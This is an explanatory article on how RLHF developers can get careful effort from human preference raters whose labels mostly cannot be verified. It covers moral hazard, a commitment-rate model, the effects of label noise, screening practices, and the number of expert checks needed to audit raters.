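# Getting careful effort from human feedback annotators when most of their labels cannot be verified

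## Preference labels and the rater's hidden choice of effort

Developers train a large language model on a large amount of text, then adjust it so that people find its answers useful and safe. Much of that adjustment relies on comparisons in which a person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses generated by a model, then picks the better response. The prompt and its two responses are a preference pair, and the rater's pick is a preference label. The developer pays raters directly or through a data vendor. The best-known training method that uses these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

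Developers ask for comparisons because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. Another reason, which Lambert gives in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Most of these judgements have no answer key. Nobody can look up which of two short poems is better, or which of two replies to a grieving user. A rater who skims the responses finishes sooner than one who reads both, and without an answer key, the company that buys the labels has a hard time telling the two raters apart.

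### From a preference pair to a trained model

Labels enter training through a probability model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it makes the chance that a person prefers one response depend on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

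Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

In the RLHF route, a neural network called the reward model learns to compute r. For each pair, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, training lowers −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A single bad label has little effect, but the reward model learns any habit that runs through thousands of labels, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that raters with that habit would prefer.

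The other common route, direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't use a separate reward model. Its score for a response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point and β is a constant. The score is high when training has made the response more likely than it was at the start. DPO puts this score into the same Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Raters often give more detail than a choice between two responses, such as "A is much better", but Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his course that almost everyone reduces these judgements to chosen and rejected before training.

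### What human labels are still for

AI judges now supply many of these labels, but Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. He adds that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, but ignores the human labels and uses an open reward model for all the scoring.

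Other training recipes still use human feedback. The reward model of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two datasets labelled by human raters. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains an AI judge that reasons in words, and a fifth of its 60,000 training pairs include supervision derived from human-written critiques, so the scarce human contribution is the reason for a verdict more than the verdict itself.

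Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether preference data reflect real preferences, identify safety training, personalization and evaluation as the areas where such data remain central. The market supports this at least partly. Lambert reports that Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models side by side, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such evaluations to companies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work the company buys from people through data platforms (clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*). The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's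 human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Many of those exchanges were open conversation or deliberate attacks on the model, so the number of preference labels among them is unknown.

A small contract for preference labels costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Lambert says teams should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

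### What the company cannot see

Suppose a rater earns a fixed sum for each pair of responses they compare. Reading two long responses and checking their claims takes six minutes, while skimming them takes one. Either way, the company receives a single letter, A or B.

Economists use the term moral hazard for situations in which one party chooses whether to take on a burden that benefits another party, who cannot observe the choice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference labels, drawing on a literature that goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1979 work. The company writes a contract, and the rater, knowing its terms, then decides how much care to take. In this model, even an honest rater will take less care when tired if the contract gives no incentive to be careful.

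Survey researchers call this behaviour satisficing, a term the psychologist Jon Krosnick brought into their field in 1991. It means giving a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. A respondent who ticks the first acceptable option on every page is satisficing, but may still feel cooperative.

In many jobs, a worker's hidden effort eventually shows in the product. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why it does not in preference labeling. First, careful people disagree about which response is better, so a single label is not proof that the rater skimmed. Second, the product is a language model trained later on the pooled labels of many raters, often with AI-generated data mixed in. If that model disappoints, nobody can trace the fault to a particular rater's lack of effort.

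### The commitment-rate model

To reason about effort that nobody observes, Liu and colleagues use a deliberately simple model. For each pair, a hidden variable V records whether the rater judged with care (V = 1) or did not (V = 0). Let p be the share of careful people in the population who prefer response A. Then

$$P(\text{picks A} \mid V=1) = p, \qquad P(\text{picks A} \mid V=0) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(V=1) = \eta$$

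The number η (eta) is the commitment rate, the share of items that the rater judges with care. The rest are coin flips. Averaging over V gives

$$P(\text{picks A}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac12 + \eta\left(p - \frac12\right)$$

Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer A in a given pair, and a rater has η = 0.5. Half the time, the rater judges carefully and picks A with probability 0.7, which contributes 0.35. The other half, the rater flips a coin, which contributes 0.25. Carelessness therefore lowers the chance of the rater picking A from 70% to 60%, and the company sees only one label from that rater for the pair.

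Now suppose this rater picks B. Was that a careless label? A careful B has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and a coin-flip B has 0.25, so the chance that care lay behind it is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. That is too high for an accusation. The answer depends heavily on how clear the pair is:

| Careful raters who prefer A | Rater with η = 1 picks A | Rater with η = 0.5 picks A | Chance that a B from the η = 0.5 rater was careful |
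|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 72.5% | 9% |

A label gives no evidence of the rater's effort when careful raters would split evenly between the two responses, but it gives a good deal when one response is clearly better. A company that wants to learn about effort from labels alone therefore has to get most of its information from clear pairs, even though it most wanted careful human opinions on the close ones.

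The model has limits that matter later. It holds η constant across items, though a real rater may read the short responses and skim the long ones. It treats careful raters as differing only as random draws from one population, which excludes careful raters who lack the knowledge to judge. It also treats a careless label as a coin flip, though hurried raters may well rely on the same cue.

### Four causes of a disputed label

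A label that goes against the majority, or against an expert, can come about in four ways, and money acts on them very differently.

The rater may have been careless, able to judge the pair but unwilling to take the time. This is the moral hazard case, and tying pay to some measure of quality addresses it directly.

A rater may also choose the wrong answer for lack of skill. Someone can read two answers about a drug interaction with full attention and still pick the one that is fluent but wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists this error among the common faults of preference data and gives fact-checking, expert labels and answers grounded in retrieved documents as remedies. A bonus can persuade a rater to look up a claim but can't replace training in pharmacology, although a higher rate may attract people who have that training.

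Differences of taste are a third cause of disagreement between raters. One may want a detailed answer that another finds too long, even though both have read it properly. Raters may also interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can apply their own definition consistently, so this kind of disagreement calls for clearer instructions. Paying raters more for matching other people can make these labels worse, because it gives them a reason to report other people's tastes instead of their own.

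Finally, the rater may have no opinion at all. Political scientists have studied such answers since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same policy question when asked months apart. The labelling form can make this worse. The eight-point scale of some early RLHF projects lacks the middle option for a tie that a five-point scale usually has, so a rater with no preference must invent one. Extra pay may get the rater to spend longer on such a pair, but the extra time won't create a preference, so a tie button would record more information.

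An experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests that people may hold these judgements weakly. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the comparisons, they were shown the response they had rejected, told they had chosen it, and asked why. They reported the swap in only 9% of cases. In the rest, they usually wrote a justification, which was no shorter and took no less time than their ordinary ones. The 9% figure probably understates how often people noticed, because Wu counted a detection only when a participant objected explicitly, and 40% of participants showed some form of awareness of the swaps. The experiment also doesn't separate carelessness from lack of opinion, since a person who barely read the pair would behave like one who read it and had no preference. But Ghafouri and colleagues find that raters contradict themselves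 even when they pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the only cause.

The commitment-rate model cannot separate these cases either. A person without an opinion produces labels much like coin flips, which will show up in the measured η as lack of effort. A manager who then cuts that person's pay is penalizing them for being given a question on which they had no opinion.

### What random labels do to a trained model

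Most experiments on how much damage careless labels do count wrong labels rather than careless ones, and comparing the two requires a conversion. A rater who guesses at random is right half the time. On pairs with a clear answer, a rater with commitment rate η therefore gets a share (1 − η)/2 of the labels wrong, which is 25% at η = 0.5 and 50% at η = 0.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early reference point for how wrong labels affect training. The study trained a large reward model, treated its labels as correct, and corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%. It then used the corrupted labels to train a small language model (770 million parameters) with DPO on summaries and dialogue. Below 30% wrong labels, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the model's win rate against its starting version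 by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% wrong labels, which corresponds to an effort level of η = 0.1, where nine labels out of ten are coin flips.

Im and Li (2025) explain this tolerance in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They prove that when a model's internal representations separate the preferred from the rejected cases well, and there are enough samples, random label flips leave the error on new pairs close to zero until the flip rate ε comes near one half. When the separation is poor, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². They also trained Llama models with three and eight billion parameters on two sets of statements. As predicted, accuracy on the well-separated set withstood more noise, while accuracy on the other soon fell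 almost in a straight line.

Substituting ε = (1 − η)/2 into that expression gives 1/η². By this rough scaling, raters who put effort into half their items must label four times as many pairs to teach the model as much as raters who put effort into all of them, and at η = 0.25 they must label sixteen times as many. A vendor whose raters put effort into half their items therefore saves money only if it charges less than a quarter of the price per label.

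Benchmark scores tend to hide the harm from careless labeling. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Guessing earns about 0.5 on this test. The model scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters and 0.532 with all of them. A buyer of labels who saw only the 0.722 might not guess that three quarters of them were random.

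Wu found that swapping preference labels shrinks a reward model's score gaps more than it lowers its accuracy. Swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality audits would notice. The reward margin, which is the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, halved at 16% swaps in a model of 86 million parameters and at 33% in one of two billion. The worked item shows why the two measures differ. Under Bradley-Terry, a 70% preference means a score gap of 0.85, and the 60% that a half-committed rater delivers means a gap of 0.41. The better response still scores higher, so accuracy holds, but the gap is about half as large. The smaller gap matters when a developer uses the scores to select responses. Wu generated 64 responses per prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The gain from doing so shrank as corruption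 rose and vanished at 50% swaps, even though the corrupted reward model still gave higher scores.

It also matters which pairs the errors fall on. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Carelessness would do less damage than the first swap, because it would randomize the close pairs rather than reverse them all. Still, real noise seems to be concentrated on hard cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy and argues that disagreement rises with the ambiguity of the prompt. The 39% doesn't measure idleness, because it includes all four causes of a disputed label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) shows that DPO's performance drops quickly as item-dependent flips become more common.

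### Why random errors average out and shared errors do not

Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters but its type does not. However, their three types were all errors without a common direction, unlike the errors that arise when many raters follow the same cue.

For the same pair, 70% of careful raters prefer A, η is 0.5, and careless raters choose at random, so each label favors A with probability 0.6. One label matches the majority view of careful raters 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine raters 73%, and a vote of 101 raters about 98%. Carelessness weakens the signal here but doesn't reverse it, so collecting more labels can make up for it.

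Now suppose the careless raters pick the longer response, and B is longer. The chance that a rater picks A falls to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 35%. The majority of nine raters matches the careful majority's view 17% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost never does, so buying more labels makes the wrong answer more certain. Two raters also agree more often than before, 54.5% of the time instead of 52%, so a manager who tracks agreement would see an improvement.

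When each pair gets only one label, the reward model in effect averages labels across similar pairs. Random labels don't depend on any feature of the text, so their effects on the scores mostly cancel. But if raters favor longer responses, the model learns that preference because length is easy to detect. Random noise can still strengthen the link between length and reward. In Wu's runs, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped at random, perhaps because the weaker signal led the model to rely more on surface patterns already in the data.

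Averaging labels from independent raters does not remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point about raters under stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Errors fade with averaging if they are independent and centred on the true preference, but a persistent shift in one direction remains. Correlation between raters also reduces the number of labels that count as separate evidence. The argument about stress is a hypothesis they have not yet tested, but the statistics hold for any shared bias, including one that raters pick up because it saves time.

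## Selecting raters and making careful work easier

Before setting any bonus, a project can choose raters who are able to judge the material, tell them plainly what to judge, and design the task so that careful work takes less time. This last step reduces the incentive to skim without changing pay. If a comparison takes six minutes to do carefully and one minute to skim, a rater saves five minutes by skimming. A redesign that cuts the careful comparison to three minutes reduces that saving to two.

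### How early projects screened raters

Early RLHF work showed that raters and researchers could prefer different texts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project by Ziegler and colleagues in which people picked the best of four texts, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but raters agreed with researchers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

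Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put more effort into selecting and training raters for a simpler task, choosing the better of two summaries. Candidates went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The project kept people who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. On the comparisons that researchers had labelled most, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

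*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses, wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but treated both as soft cut-offs. They also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them, and these raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The comparison gives no sign that screening increased agreement, but it isn't a fair test, because the project recruited the two groups separately and agreement can rise when people share a shortcut.

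For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic selected raters by their writing rather than their labels. Writing was easier to check, and they guessed that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge responses well. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assessed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data. Raters and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The gap between this and Stiennon's 77% does not measure the value of Stiennon's screening, because open conversation leaves more room for taste than a summary of a known text.

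Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists a longer series of tests, including a 50-minute language exam and two sets of questions on which candidates had to match the company's judgements. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, finds it unclear whether the people who supplied preference labels took these tests, and finds nothing about this in Meta's later reports. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset in which raters marked the steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Candidates labelled 30 questions and had to match the researchers on 75% of them. A mathematical step is usually right or wrong, so a low score on this test is better evidence of poor skill than a low score on a test of preferences.

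### What projects of 2025 and 2026 disclose

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The most complete recent accounts come from open datasets and academic evaluations.

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish language model whose preference raters were partly project staff and partly outsiders chosen from 70 applicants. Applicants rated responses, corrected faulty ones and explained their low ratings. *HPSv3* (2025), a paper on image preferences, drew its entrance test from 600 pairs that 20 professional artists had labelled. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset that used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. The project relied on credentials for specialist work: a relevant degree for science, software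 engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages.

Three evaluations set very different standards for admitting raters. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared candidates with experts who held doctorates and admitted 167 of 787. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in German TikTok content, kept six of eight recruits. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long video, relied on workers' past records on Mechanical Turk.

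Several of these projects report agreement as kappa (κ) or alpha (α). Both correct for chance, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means only as much as expected by chance.

| Project | Test and pass mark | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Shared training set; minimum speed and agreement, figures unpublished | 77% rater–researcher |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 75% on flags and rankings; 6/7 for writing | 72.6% among raters |
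| Bai and colleagues | Quality of written dialogue; no mark for labels | 63% rater–researcher |
| *Llama 2* | 80% on 42 questions; more than 26 of 31 on another set | None given with the tests |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | 75% on 30 questions | None given with the test |
| Kocoń and colleagues | 100 items with expert labels; pass mark unpublished | None given with the test |
| *HPSv3* | 16 of 20 pairs | 80% convergence among the artists |
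| Wang and colleagues | Credentials for specialist subjects | κ = 0.89, after filtering |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | Correlation of 0.65 with experts on each of four qualities, 20 texts | α = 0.70 to 0.84, after exclusions |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 50-item test | α = 0.49 in the pilot, 0.43 in the main round |
| *PlaylistEval* | 95% approval over at least 1,000 past tasks, plus Amazon's Masters status | α = 0.78 |

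The figures in the last column come from different tasks and were measured at different stages, so they don't rank rater quality. The HelpSteer datasets show how much the timing matters. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the project kept the three closest of up to five ratings and had people review each one at least twice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.843 for preference labels after similar filtering, and 0.878 once it also dropped ties. But when *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs with three to five labels each, κ was 0.389. In MultiPref, another preference dataset, it was 0.268.

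Keeping only the closest labels guarantees some of the improvement in agreement. If five raters flip coins to choose between A and B, at least three will choose the same option, so the three closest labels always agree perfectly. HelpSteer3's finer scale weakens this effect without removing it. Its κ of 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the labels that were kept, and is weak evidence of how carefully the raters worked. A buyer should ask a vendor for the agreement figure from before any labels were removed.

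### Instructions, pilots and feedback

Stiennon and colleagues did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. During the work, raters had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls with researchers. The researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other, and on 65% to 80% of the others. Some of the higher agreement probably came from noticing a missed detail, and some from one person deferring to the other.

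PLLuM's raters began with a pilot on 100 items that experts had already labelled. Each rater received a report on their errors, and group meetings covered difficult cases. Only raters who then matched the experts well enough moved on to live work. Explaining errors before selecting raters gives candidates who misread the guidelines a chance to correct the mistake.

Sometimes the instructions are the problem. During labelling for *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labelled by 70 full-time workers, there were repeated disputes over what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful prompt. After the labelling scheme was changed, agreement between raters and researchers in quality checks rose by about 15%, though practice may have contributed, since no comparison group kept using the old scheme. In the TikTok project, agreement did not rise after the pilot. Pairwise agreement ranged from 56–69%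 on contested topics to over 90% on clear ones, which suggests that the mix of items matters at least as much as the raters' experience.

Vendors also train raters in ways the buyer may not see. In HelpSteer3, raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while raters from a second vendor, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect the vendors trained their raters differently, though the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier.

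### Lowering the cost of a careful answer

The average HelpSteer3 item has about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each. That is roughly a thousand words, or four minutes of reading before the rater checks any claims. The most direct way to save time is to shorten the item. In the first phase of PRM800K, raters spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, so in the second phase the task ended at the first wrong step. *PlaylistEval* kept its answers whole and underlined the differences between them, and raters could turn the underlining off. About 93% of its ratings matched the intended answer, but each pair was built to have a winner, and *PlaylistEval* reports no trial without underlining.

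Asking raters about accuracy and style separately keeps fluent writing from masking errors. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues collected separate scores and found that human-written summaries beat those of five AI models on informativeness and faithfulness, while two of the models scored higher on coherence. A single overall choice would not have shown that trade-off. But separate questions give raters more work and can confuse them. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers learned in early consultations that raters might struggle to judge helpfulness apart from harmlessness, and wrote guides to explain the distinction.

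Raters need the means and the time to check facts. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and their raters often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. PRM800K gave raters the correct final answer to each problem but withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one method. HelpSteer3 encouraged web searches and banned AI tools. By contrast, the guideline for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) included passages on using language models. The project deleted those passages when it adapted the guideline for AI judges.

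*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports the best experiment on answer formats, including one with an option for "no clear difference". In it, 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, with two people per pair. Each person judged the same pairs twice, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two responses, with "none" allowed. In the direct comparison, raters expressed no preference in 20% of labels. Without that option, a fully careful rater who had to guess on a fifth of the pairs would look like one with η = 0.8.

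The two formats produced nearly the same agreement about which response was better (κ was 0.38 from the scores and 0.40 from the direct choices). But people gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, and mostly different pairs caused serious disagreement in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. Their design can't fully establish this, because nobody repeated the task in the same format, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary inconsistency. The experiment also measured agreement, not accuracy or effort.

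A tie button gives a satisficing rater an answer that takes no thought and is hard to prove wrong. PLLuM allowed ties only in exceptional cases, and capped skipped items at 40% for rankings and 5% for ratings. A scale with weak and strong preferences is a reasonable compromise. Bai and colleagues threw out the weakest preferences, but Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels, though less useful than confident ones, still improved the reward model. It seems better to record how strong each preference is and decide later whether to train on the weak ones.

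HelpSteer3 also required a reason of 10 to 50 words for each choice. To give a specific reason, raters have to read at least part of both responses, and the reason gives reviewers something to inspect. But a plausible reason doesn't show that the rater weighed the responses before choosing, since people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had never made. Stiennon and colleagues instead had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This added work, but it exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss.

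Neither project compared labels with and without the writing. Lambert says more generally that the effects of small interface changes are not well studied. There is even less evidence on session length. PLLuM's senior reviewers looked for signs of fatigue in finished labels, which may identify tired raters but does not prevent fatigue. Limiting hours is sensible, but a project that does so should test the limit, for instance by comparing expert agreement early and late in a shift.

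### What an entrance test cannot select for

Agreement with researchers is a doubtful pass mark when researchers disagree among themselves. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally clear, each researcher must side with the majority view about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. An equally careful candidate taking a test like *HPSv3*'s, which requires 16 correct answers out of 20, would have only a 34% chance of passing if one researcher's choices were the answer key. The chance would be 79% if the key were the majority view of many careful judges. A test should therefore use pairs on which several experts agreed independently.

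Screening raters against an answer key can exclude legitimate views, even when the key is sound. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes projects that use raters to extend the researchers' own judgement from those that treat raters as independent evidence. It places InstructGPT in the first group and Anthropic's 2022 data in the second. Screening for agreement suits a company that wants raters to apply its written policy. It defeats the purpose of a project such as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which asked 3,603 people in five countries for their own opinions rather than asking them to apply a rubric. *Safe RLHF* set its agreement target below 100% partly because full agreement could import the research team's biases. Removing raters who disagree may not improve training either. When Stiennon and colleagues left out raters with poorer agreement,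 the reward model did not improve. A safer screen tests reading, subject knowledge and understanding of the guidelines, and does not score questions of taste.

An entrance test also measures what people can do when they know they are being watched. The candidate who matches the majority 84% of the time may judge only half the items carefully once admitted. Their match rate then falls to 67%, at which they would pass the 20-item test only 16% of the time. But they took the test at full effort, so their score doesn't predict this drop. PRM800K's researchers kept mixing test questions into the ordinary work after admission and removed raters whose quality fell too far.

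## Checking a sample against trusted answers

To find out how raters work after the entrance test, a project has to spot-check their everyday labels against answers it trusts. It can mix gold questions, which are items with known answers, into the ordinary pairs without marking them. It can also draw a random sample of finished labels and ask an expert to judge the same pairs.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 298 papers on text datasets that people had labelled or written. Only 9% of the papers mentioned control questions, and only 18% reported an error rate. The median inspected sample was 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. For preference labels, 200 items can be more than enough or far too few, depending on which pairs are in the sample.

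### Two ways to run a spot check

To build a pool of gold questions, several experts independently label candidate pairs before the work starts, and the project team keeps the pairs they agree on. The team then mixes these pairs into each rater's queue at random positions and scores the answers automatically. The experts only have to label the pairs once to test all the raters, and each rater's score is available the same day.

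In expert re-labelling, the project draws a random sample of labels from each finished batch, and an expert judges those pairs without seeing what the rater chose. The sample has to be random because, as Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, checking only labels that software flags as suspicious gives a biased error rate, even though it finds more mistakes per hour. They also advise sampling independent units. If ten pairs come from one long conversation, a rater who misread the opening may get all ten wrong, so the project should draw whole conversations rather than single pairs.

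Re-labelling covers the work the company is paying for, including close calls, whereas a gold pool covers only pairs with known answers. But close calls reveal little about a rater's care, so checking care by re-labelling takes a great deal of expert time.

### What agreement with an expert measures

Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers response A in a given pair, and q the chance that the expert does. In the commitment-rate model, a rater with commitment rate η picks A with probability ½ + η(p − ½). The rater and the expert match when both pick A or both pick B. If they choose independently, the chance of a match is

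$$\Big[\tfrac12+\eta\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\Big]q+\Big[\tfrac12-\eta\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\Big](1-q)=\tfrac12+2\eta\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

Liu, Wang and colleagues write this more compactly:

$$P(\text{match})=\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2},\qquad c=4\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

A rater who guesses at random matches the expert half the time on any pair. A fully careful rater matches the expert with probability (1 + c)/2, so care can raise the match rate by at most c/2. With p = q = 0.7, c is 0.16, and a fully careful rater matches the expert only 58% of the time.

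Now suppose the company wants to tell a rater with η = 0.8 from one with η = 1, with a 5% chance of error each way. Call the two match rates a₀ and a₁. A standard approximation for the number of checks is

$$n\approx\left[\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}+\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}\right)}{a_1-a_0}\right]^2$$

where 1.645 is the point that cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution.

| p = q | c | Match rate at η = 1 | Match rate at η = 0.8 | Checks needed per rater |
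|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 58.0% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 68.0% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 82.0% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 94.2% | 85.3% | about 120 |

An expert who spends six minutes on each pair would need 1,000 hours per rater for the top row and 12 hours per rater for the bottom row. In the bottom row, a pass mark of 109 matches out of 120 fails about 5% of fully committed raters and passes about 5% of those at η = 0.8.

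Mixing close pairs with clear ones also makes the overall match rate less informative. If half the sampled pairs have p = q = 0.97 and half have p = q = 0.7, a company that looks only at that rate needs about 770 checks, more than six times the 120 it would need with clear pairs alone. An auditor who can tell which pairs are clear should therefore score them separately.

A company won't know c in advance, but can estimate it by having trusted people label the same sample as the expert. If they work with full care, they match the expert (1 + c)/2 of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies c = 0.46. With that value of c, distinguishing η = 0.8 from η = 1 would take about 1,050 expert checks per rater, several times as many as most audits include.

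More checks won't help if careful raters lean towards A and the expert leans towards B, because c in the formula is then negative. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, a rater making full effort matches the expert 42% of the time and one flipping a coin matches 50%, so the check penalizes careful work on such pairs. This can happen when the expert likes long technical answers but the raters, like the product's users, don't.

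### Estimates from four preference datasets

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many checks real data would need. They assigned each pair of responses in four datasets a probability that people would prefer one over the other. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork-Reward-Preference, the probabilities came from reward models whose confidence they had corrected against the recorded labels. They used human ratings for HelpSteer and GPT-4 scores for UltraFeedback. They then calculated the smallest total error that any test could achieve with a given number of checked labels.

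Bringing the total error down to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checks on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and far fewer on Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. These are best-case figures, because the hypothetical test uses the true preference probability of every pair to give more weight to the clear ones. An auditor who only counts matches will need more checks, which is why the table above gives much larger numbers for close pairs.

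The probabilities are uncertain. UltraFeedback's probabilities come from an AI judge, so they may not reflect where people would disagree. The Skywork figure may make the method look better than it is, since the team that curated the pairs also built the reward model that scored them.

Still, expert checks are expensive. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' example, a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, and a weekly assessment would need a few hundred expert checks for each rater. A company that can afford so many expert hours could have the experts do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the experts. This is a strong argument against auditing each rater on randomly drawn pairs, but a weaker one against auditing a whole batch, where a few hundred checks can cover the work of fifty people.

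### Setting the number and the pass mark

Gold questions need fewer checks because the project chooses clear pairs and settles the answers in advance. If the answer key is right and careful raters answer 97% of the questions correctly, c is 0.94. A test of about 80 questions that allows five mistakes can then distinguish η = 0.8 from η = 1, with an error rate of roughly 5% in each direction.

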